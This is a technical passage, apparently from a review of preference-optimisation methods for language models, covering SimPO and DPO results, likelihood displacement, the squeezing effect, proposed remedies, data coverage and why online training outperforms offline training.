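Tuning may account for some of the remaining lead. Meng and colleagues searched learning rates for every method, but they tried up to 12 combinations of beta and $\gamma$ for SimPO and only three values of beta for DPO. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the dataset with better labels, SimPO led DPO by only 0.8 points with length control and trailed by 1.1 points without it. Yang and colleagues' scores were much lower overall, even for the untrained model, so the evaluations differed too.

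#### Costs outside chat

SimPO's loss has no term that explicitly keeps the model close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two stayed fairly small, which they attribute to small learning rates and varied data. However, they measured it on the chosen answers of held-out pairs, which can miss changes in the model's other outputs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, doubling the learning rate from 5e-7 to 1e-6 raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 44.6% to 53.7%, but lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 77.0% to 57.4%, compared with 78.5% for the starting model. Gemma 2 models showed no such trade-off.

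A reference model does not always prevent this kind of drop in accuracy. In the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment, which used a different version of the mathematics test, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. ORPO's imitation term protected accuracy better, keeping it at 64.6%, although ORPO's chat results were much worse.

### Reference-free losses and prospect theory

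SimPO and ORPO are not human-aware losses under Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition, which requires a log-ratio to a reference model. But SimPO misses the definition only narrowly. Take a reference model that gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. An answer's log-probability under this model is $-|y| \log V$, so its length-normalised score is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \log V$$

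The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference. Using the rejected answer as the reference point and $\log \sigma(z - \gamma)$ as the value function then gives the SimPO loss. Training with SimPO is therefore equivalent to training with a human-aware loss whose reference model produces random text. SimPO still compares the chosen answer with a baseline, but it no longer measures gains and losses from the model's starting point.

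If being human-aware explained good performance, replacing a sensible reference model with random text should hurt performance. In ablations by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO did get worse without its reference model. But in experiments by Meng and colleagues, SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four original settings, ahead of DPO and KTO, which are both human-aware.

The same experiments suggest that imitation terms hurt performance. Four other losses without a reference model, including ORPO and SLiC, did worse than DPO in every setting, and all four contain an imitation term, which SimPO lacks. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, its length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. This fits the suggestion that imitation, rather than the missing reference model, limited SLiC and conditional SFT in the comparison by Ethayarajh and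 colleagues.

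## What training does to the probability of each answer

A preference loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as the earlier comparison of policies A and B showed. This often happens in training, even though DPO's gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, because all answers get their probabilities from the same parameters. A step that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, including answers that appear nowhere in the data.

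### A three-answer example

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt. Each answer has two fixed features. The model multiplies each feature by its own trainable weight and adds the results to get the answer's score. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get probabilities. The chosen answer has features (1, 0), the rejected answer has (0.9, 0.1) and the third answer has (1, −1). Both weights start at zero, so each answer starts with a probability of one third.

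The margin grows fastest when the weights move in the direction of the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, which is (0.1, −0.1). One such step adds 0.1 to the chosen answer's score, 0.08 to the rejected answer's and 0.2 to the third answer's.

| Steps | Chosen | Rejected | Third | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 32.4% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 0.02 |
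| 10 | 22.0% | 18.0% | 59.9% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.0006% | 99.995% | 2 |

The margin grows throughout, and with beta at 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Yet after 100 steps the model almost never gives the chosen answer. The chosen and rejected answers are so similar that subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they have in common, and the third answer lies further along the remaining direction than the chosen one does. This is harmless if the third answer is a paraphrase of the chosen answer, but if it means the opposite, training has failed even though the loss has improved.

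### Likelihood displacement in language models

Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They use the term when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even though the loss is also falling. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

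Researchers had previously attributed the fall in the chosen answer's probability to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained the model in each run on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and used one-token answers. They first used SFT to teach the model the chosen token, then ran DPO. The table gives the largest fall in that token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

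| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
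| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the chosen token, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of both. IPO gave similar results, so the logistic curve isn't the cause.

The explanation follows the three-answer example. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. The token vectors act as the features. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the difference between their vectors has little to do with negation, and the vector for "Yes" may lie further along that difference than the vector for "No" does.

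For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter too. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen answer's tokens and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. But some of the score's success may come from length. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a pair with a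 long rejected answer tends to get a high score regardless of the answers' content.

#### Lost refusals

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model and labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the preferred one.

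After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain this, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. The refusal rate also fell when the training data contained only pairs of refusals, or only pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. Each model had written the answers it was trained on, so off-policy data can't be the only cause of displacement.

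### When the two answers move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition that predicts which way each answer will move. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

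where $C$ is positive. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ appears in both formulas, a link that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. There are three possible outcomes:

| Inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than the chosen gradient's squared length only | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than the rejected gradient's squared length only | Rises further | Rises |

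In the three-answer example, the squared lengths are 0.091 for the chosen gradient and 0.164 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 0.118. The formulas predict changes of −0.027 for the chosen answer and −0.047 for the rejected one, close to the actual −0.028 and −0.048. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the longer gradient in practice, which makes both answers likely to lose probability.

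Shared wording makes the inner product of the two answers' gradients larger. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. The chosen answer gained probability when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It lost probability when both answers ended in the same extra words, and lost more when that ending was longer. The gradients opposed each other at the word that differed but were closely aligned at the identical words.

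The one-word result seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, who saw the chosen answer's probability fall sharply with one-token answers. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability must rise in this case, but they assume that training changes only the last layer, where every token has its own weights. In Razin and colleagues' theory, training also changes the hidden embedding, which all tokens share. The starting points may also have mattered, because SFT had already raised most of the chosen tokens in Razin and colleagues' table above 0.8, which left little room for a further rise.

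*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on one pair also affects answers with related meanings in other pairs, and suggests this as another cause of displacement.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities must add up to one, so when training lowers the total probability of the labelled answers, some other answers must become more likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies how an update on one example changes the model's predictions on another. The effect depends on the model's current probabilities, how similar the two examples' gradients are, and how strongly and in which direction the loss pushes. Raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of similar answers, much as training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 makes it more likely to predict a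 9.

When training pushes down an unlikely answer, the most likely answer's score rises the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, each with a score that can be adjusted independently. A gradient step of size one against the least likely answer lowers its score by 0.99. It also raises each other answer's score by that answer's probability, so the other three scores rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09.

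| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Change in score | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| After | 68.3% | 25.3% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

Training directly pushed down only D, but B and C lost far more probability. If the chosen answer is B or C, the upward push on it has to make up for this drop. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely and the model strongly favours one answer. DPO's weight does little to prevent this, because it depends on the margin and not on the rejected answer's own probability. Even a very unlikely rejected answer gets a weight of one half at the start of training.

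Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models and tracked the probabilities of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both. All of these fell during DPO. But the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. The predictions therefore became more concentrated, although these tokens need not form an answer that the model would write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

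Later work finds the same pattern. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on Pythia-410M lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, but raised that of the most likely output by 5.85. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to easy rejected answers whose gradients DPO doesn't weaken enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids sharp regions.

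### Remedies

#### Pushing the chosen answer up

The simplest remedy adds a likelihood term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, to the preference loss. This is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, and it strengthens the upward push on that answer without changing the downward push on the rejected one. But the two answers' gradients are still entangled, so the stronger upward push can also raise the rejected answer. In the three-answer example, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls only if the upward push is between 1.29 and 1.40 times as strong as the downward push. At 1.5 times, both rise. Yuan and colleagues propose setting this ratio to the length of the rejected answer's gradient divided by the length of the chosen answer's, which gives 1.34 here, within the range.

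DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an upward push only when the chosen answer has become less likely than under the reference model. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta m - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

With beta at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 1, the loss of policy A from the earlier comparison stays at 0.66 because its chosen answer has gained probability. The loss of policy B rises to 1.06. While the penalty is active, the upward push on the chosen answer is $(\beta + \lambda)/\beta$ times the downward push on the rejected one, or 11 times with these settings. The rejected answer's probability may therefore well rise until the chosen answer's has recovered.

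Both remedies stop training from lowering the probability of the chosen answer. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers, while DPO-Positive and three losses with likelihood terms raised it. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to DPO also prevented the fall in refusals.

#### Changing the data

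Razin and colleagues raised the refusal rate more by filtering the data than by adding the SFT term. They ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, so the filter mostly favoured pairs with one of each. A simpler rule that keeps only these mixed pairs might achieve much of the same benefit. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that pairs of similar responses may still contain useful information, and proposes using them as comparison signals instead of training on their margins directly.

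Ren and Sutherland changed the SFT data instead. They trained the model to imitate the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Judges then compared the resulting model with one that had gone through ordinary SFT and the same DPO training:

| Passes of DPO | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | 47.3% | 65.2% | 69.3% | 66.7% |
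| Win rate, Claude as judge | 46.8% | 51.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% |

Training the model to imitate bad answers before DPO made it slightly worse at first but better after DPO, as the squeezing account predicts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the supposed cause. However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate that cause, since the extra answers also gave the model more varied text to learn from.

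#### Controlling the total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise changes in the combined probability of the two answers. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar p_w + \bar p_l}{\bar p_w^{\,\text{ref}} + \bar p_l^{\,\text{ref}}}\right)^2$$

This lets probability move from the rejected answer to the chosen one but discourages it from moving from either one to a third answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method improved AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%. The DPO version also normalises for length, which can raise win rates by itself. The SimPO version is a cleaner test of the penalty because SimPO already had length normalisation.

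*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Many divergences are averages of a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The paper proves that a loss can resist displacement only if $f$ is lowest at $t = 1$ or above, though this condition may not be sufficient. KL divergence fails it because its function, $t \log t$, is lowest at about $t = 0.37$. A new loss that meets the condition, SquaredPO, performed about as well as DPO and held up better under long training, but the main tests used only one model and one dataset.

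#### Combining SFT and DPO

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, address DPO's tendency to move probability to answers that nobody preferred, especially those that were already likely before DPO. Their bilevel method solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem keeps the model's main weights good at imitating chosen answers. The outer problem trains a small set of added weights with DPO, and penalises pairs in which the rejected answer has the longer gradient. If the chosen answer's gradient is longer, the inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the chosen gradient's squared length, so the chosen answer's probability can't fall. Jian and colleagues present the penalty as a way to stop rejected answers from becoming more likely, but their own bound implies that this can still happen when the chosen gradient is longer.

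On school mathematics, the method did better than SFT alone, while plain DPO did worse:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3 | 44.3 | 35.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 54.4 |

The method both continues imitation during preference training and adds the gradient penalty, so these scores don't show how much the two-level design contributes. The models are also very small by 2026 standards.

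### When displacement does harm

Losses that prevent displacement by raising the chosen answer's probability don't always produce better models. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six settings. They then used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other models. The best results usually came at a middling likelihood of the chosen answers, and performance could fall at higher likelihoods, which they call likelihood over-optimisation. Adding a likelihood term to DPO had little effect on performance when it barely changed the likelihood, and it didn't prevent over-optimisation when it raised the likelihood. The settings also changed other things, including how far the policy moved from the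 reference model, so the results show a correlation and don't prove that likelihood itself affects performance.

A moderate fall can be harmless for a purely mathematical reason. For answers sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big) \le 0$$

If SFT has taught the reference model to produce answers like the chosen ones, the chosen answers' average log-probability will fall whenever the policy changes, even if the policy improves. If both answers in each pair are samples from the reference model, the same applies to their combined average, so the chosen answers can still gain probability while the rejected ones lose it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work that concludes from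 the first case that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely, but the second case shows that this is too strong in general.

The fall in a chosen answer's probability may also come from only a few words. Im and colleagues found that after DPO most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer had typically lost about 10, making it some 22,000 times less likely. One such token is enough to make the exact chosen answer very improbable. The model may use another word there and write an equally good answer, which would explain how DPO can improve answers while making the chosen ones less likely.

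Some tasks have more good alternatives to the chosen answer than others. An open question in a chat has many good answers, while a mathematics problem has one correct result and an unsafe request has few acceptable responses other than refusal. Shi and colleagues found that a higher likelihood of chosen answers went with better recall of facts on two question-answering tests, but didn't reliably improve open-ended answers. This fits the results of Meng and colleagues, in which ORPO's imitation term protected accuracy in mathematics but SimPO did best in chat. Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO lowered the average log-probability of chosen answers, so protecting their likelihood can't explain which losses do best in chat.

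A rise in the likelihood of the preferred answers doesn't guarantee safety either. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12. The training data left out the answer the model originally favoured most, which was not one of the preferred answers. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the original favourite, which a developer tracking only the answers in the training data would have missed.

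Shi and colleagues propose watching the model's ten most likely next tokens instead. With DPO and IPO, probability at first spread more evenly among these tokens as the chosen answers became less likely, and performance improved. Later it began to concentrate on a few of them, often at about the time the win probability started to fall. With the hinge loss, by contrast, the total probability of the ten tokens fell, so the model picked unlikely words more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer.

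## Which answers the loss is trained on

A preference loss directly trains only the answers in its training data, and any change to other answers is a side effect. Which answers it trains on may therefore matter more than its formula. The Llama-3-8B experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this view, because moving from a fixed dataset to online training changed length-controlled win rates more than switching between KTO, DPO and GRPO did.

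### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training answers include those the policy might come to produce. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. Many annotators have compared A with B, and 75% prefer A, but nobody has compared C or D with anything. With beta at 1, the DPO loss is lowest when training has tripled the odds of A over B. All three policies below meet that condition:

| | A | B | C | D | KL divergence |
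|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 60% | 20% | 19% | 1% | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 30% | 10% | 59% | 1% | 0.44 |
| Policy 3 | 3% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 4.18 |

The loss is the same for these policies, even if D is dangerous nonsense, and more labels for A and B wouldn't change that. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves the general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, we can scale the probabilities of all the training answers to a prompt by the same factor and divide the remaining probability among the other answers in any way, and the loss stays at its minimum.

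The model determines which of these policies training reaches. If every answer had its own adjustable score, training would end close to policy 1. But a language model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so training that widens the gap between A and B can also raise the probability of C or D, as happens in likelihood displacement.

RLHF handles C and D differently because its reward model scores every answer, including those absent from its training data. Suppose it gives A a reward of 1.1, B and C a reward of 0, and D a mistaken reward of 3. The mistake does harm, but the KL penalty limits it, since the best policy under the penalty gives D a probability of 10%, at a KL divergence of 0.28.

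Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this difference formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the training answers come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that no policy makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. Since a policy could give the same answer every time, each answer needs a probability of at least $1/C$ under the reference model. Local coverage requires this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. DPO needs global coverage to guarantee good performance, even if its implicit reward is accurate on average over the data. RLHF needs only local coverage if its learned rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$, because the KL divergence of its policy from the reference model then can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

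Both guarantees are weak at realistic settings. If the typical token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so $C$ must be at least $10^{60}$. For RLHF with $R$ at 1 and beta at 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, so an answer can become up to 485 million times as likely. The theorem identifies a protection that DPO lacks, but it doesn't establish how much better RLHF will do.

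### Which comparisons carry a signal

The effect of training on an answer depends on which answers it is paired with, as well as on whether it appears in the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a single DPO step makes an answer more likely if its true win rate against the answers it is paired with is higher than the win rate implied by the policy's current implicit rewards. The implied rate is 50% before training, so a mediocre answer that beats poor ones 90% of the time becomes more likely, while the same answer becomes less likely if it is paired with excellent ones and usually loses. The derivation treats answers as independent, so it leaves out displacement.

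Comparisons between nearly equal answers teach little. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the average DPO gradient over their labels at the start of training is

$$-\beta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\Big]$$

With $p$ at one half, this is zero. Each label still causes a full-sized update, but the updates cancel one another on average.

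In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) use a related idea to choose prompts. They sample five answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the chance that each answer beats each of the others. The preference variance is the average squared distance of these chances from one half, so it lies between 0 and 0.25. It is low for a question like "Are you an AI assistant?", because the answers hardly differ, and high for a request for help with hacking a computer, because some answers comply and others refuse.

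This measure differs from the reward gap between the best and worst answers, which a single outlier can determine. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 have a preference variance of 0.08, while rewards of 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3 have the same gap but a preference variance of 0.12.

Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance in the policy's implied preferences. As stated, this bound can't hold at the start of training, when every implied preference is exactly 50%, because the variance is then zero but the gradient is not. The formula above suggests a sounder bound that uses the variance of the annotators' preferences instead. Even so, an upper bound on the gradient shows only that low-variance prompts change the policy little. High-variance prompts could still change it in the wrong direction.

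To test the measure, Guo and colleagues trained models with DPO on half of the prompts in a dataset, chosen in three ways. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and dataset | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
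| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The high-variance half did best each time, though its lead over a random half was clear only on Chatbot Arena. In another test, Llama reached 34.3% when trained on the highest-variance 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 32.5% when trained on the whole dataset. This test used the dataset's original labels, which the paper calls human, although they come from an AI model. Both runs made two passes over their data, so the full-data run made ten times as many updates. A run on a random 10% would separate the effect of choosing prompts from the effect of shorter training.

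### How sampling changes the optimum

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and every answer appears in the data, DPO has the same optimum however often each answer appears. IPO doesn't have this property. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, start from the formula for IPO's optimum,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,w(y)/\tau}$$

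where $w(y)$ is the answer's average win rate against the sampled answers and $\tau$ is the weight on the KL penalty. Changing the sample changes the opponents, and so the win rates.

Suppose that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. An answer compared with itself counts as 50%. With a uniform reference model and $\tau$ at 0.1, IPO's optimum is:

| Sampled answers | A | B | C |
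|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 26.0% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| 90% A, 5% B, 5% C | 44.6% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

A beats every other answer, but sampling the answers evenly ranks B first because B beats C so often. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution ranks such an overall winner first for every set of preferences, although some distribution does for any given set that has an overall winner. The problem disappears if preferences get stronger as answers get further apart in the ranking. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model have this property, so IPO ranks the answers correctly under any sampling distribution.

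Sampling still affects how strongly the policy favours the top answer. For example, one good answer might beat another 73% of the time, while both always beat poor answers. If 90% of the sample is poor and the two good answers make up 5% each, their win rates against the sample differ by 0.023, and IPO multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by 1.26. If the sample consists of the two good answers in equal parts, the difference is 0.23 and the odds grow tenfold. Sampling from a better policy can therefore make the next policy much less varied.

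This effect can build up when each round's policy writes answers for the next round. Chen and colleagues model this process, including cases where the reference model also follows the policy. If preferences form a cycle, like rock, paper, scissors, the policy may never settle. Suppose each of three answers beats the next 60% of the time, the reference model is fixed and uniform, and all samples are on-policy. The policy then keeps oscillating when $\tau$ is below about 0.058. If the reference model follows the policy completely, the policy oscillates at any $\tau$. If preferences instead rank the answers consistently, a reference model that follows completely makes the policy always give the top answer. This matches the earlier result that repeated syncing works like a smaller beta. Keeping some older answers in the data and anchoring the reference model to a fixed one both make training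 more stable. DPO shows the same kinds of behaviour in their analysis.

Chen and colleagues applied the update formula to preferences among four answers and did not train a language model. They derived the preferences from ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset, but compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. This can create preference cycles that no annotator would endorse, so the experiments don't show how common preference cycles are.

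### Why online training tends to win

Online training usually beats offline training. This is puzzling because the online labels often come from a reward model fitted to the same fixed dataset, in which case sampling new answers adds no human judgments. There are four main explanations besides Liu and colleagues' proposal about perceived probability.

#### Coverage

Song and colleagues argue that online methods can correct drift towards answers outside the dataset because they measure the KL penalty on the policy's own answers. They tested this with HyPO, which combines the DPO loss on fixed pairs with a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels, so any gain over DPO must come from the penalty. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval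 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below PPO's, so a better KL penalty doesn't close the whole gap. The coverage explanation also doesn't easily explain why SimPO does well in chat without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

#### Generating and classifying

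*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that offline training mainly teaches a policy to classify a fixed set of pairs. Online training keeps replacing the pairs with the policy's latest answers, so the policy never gets good at classifying any fixed set, but its answers improve. In the paper's experiments, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies ranked about half or slightly fewer correctly, yet wrote better answers.

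The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, both online and offline. In the most informative test, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, so only the order differed. On most tasks, the policy trained on shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers need to be recent but not perfectly up to date.

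This result shows only that a more varied dataset is not enough, though Tang and colleagues count it as evidence against the coverage explanation. A policy trained on shuffled data can drift towards answers that the online policy never wrote, and the saved pairs contain nothing to correct those answers. In Song and colleagues' explanation, the data has to cover the answers that the policy gives as it changes during training.

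The contrast between generating and classifying also describes the gap without fully explaining it. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled data worked nearly as well as training on online data. On two of three tasks, the gap between them shrank considerably as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters. If learning to classify prevented a model from learning to write, it's unclear why a larger policy would narrow the gap so much.

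#### Fresh samples and a push away from bad answers

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, attribute good results to losses that push down the probability of bad answers and to training on fresh samples. When losses such as DPO and PPO push bad answers down, most of the freed probability goes to answers the policy already favours. Fresh samples then show which of those answers are good. Imitation lacks this downward push and spreads probability over all the good answers in the data, so it moves more slowly towards any one of them.

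This is Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, treated here as an advantage. It helps if the policy's most probable answers are good. If one of them is bad, a fixed dataset may never include it, so the loss would never directly lower its probability. When answers are freshly sampled from the policy, the bad answer soon appears among the rejected ones, and the loss pushes its probability down.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this with rewards based only on length. In one task, shorter answers were always better, so the best answers were very rare under the starting model. In another, the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the dataset, so the best answers were common. They kept the reward model fixed and varied how long PPO used its samples before drawing new ones. Fresh samples clearly helped when the best answers were rare and made little difference when they were common. Similarly,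 when they compared DPO with imitation on chosen answers, DPO with fresh samples did best when the best answers were rare, and all the methods did about equally well when they were common.

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because DPO made refusals rarer even though they were already common and the models had written the training answers themselves. All the samples came from the starting model, so sampling again during training might have corrected the problem.

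#### Checking is easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks how fresh samples could help if they carry no new information. It proves that online and offline training reach the same solution if training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. It attributes online training's advantage to the fact that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from relatively few comparisons, and online training then only has to find a policy that does well according to that judge. Offline training has to find a policy directly, among many more possibilities.

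One experiment compared offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with the same loss, settings and number of updates. The online version drew 25 answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, which had started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO. Online DPO performed better. The reward model also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. A much smaller reward model was almost as good as a full-sized one at picking the best of several summaries, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simple. Nearly tripling the number of online examples by adding prompts hardly helped, so the online advantage doesn't seem to come from having more data.

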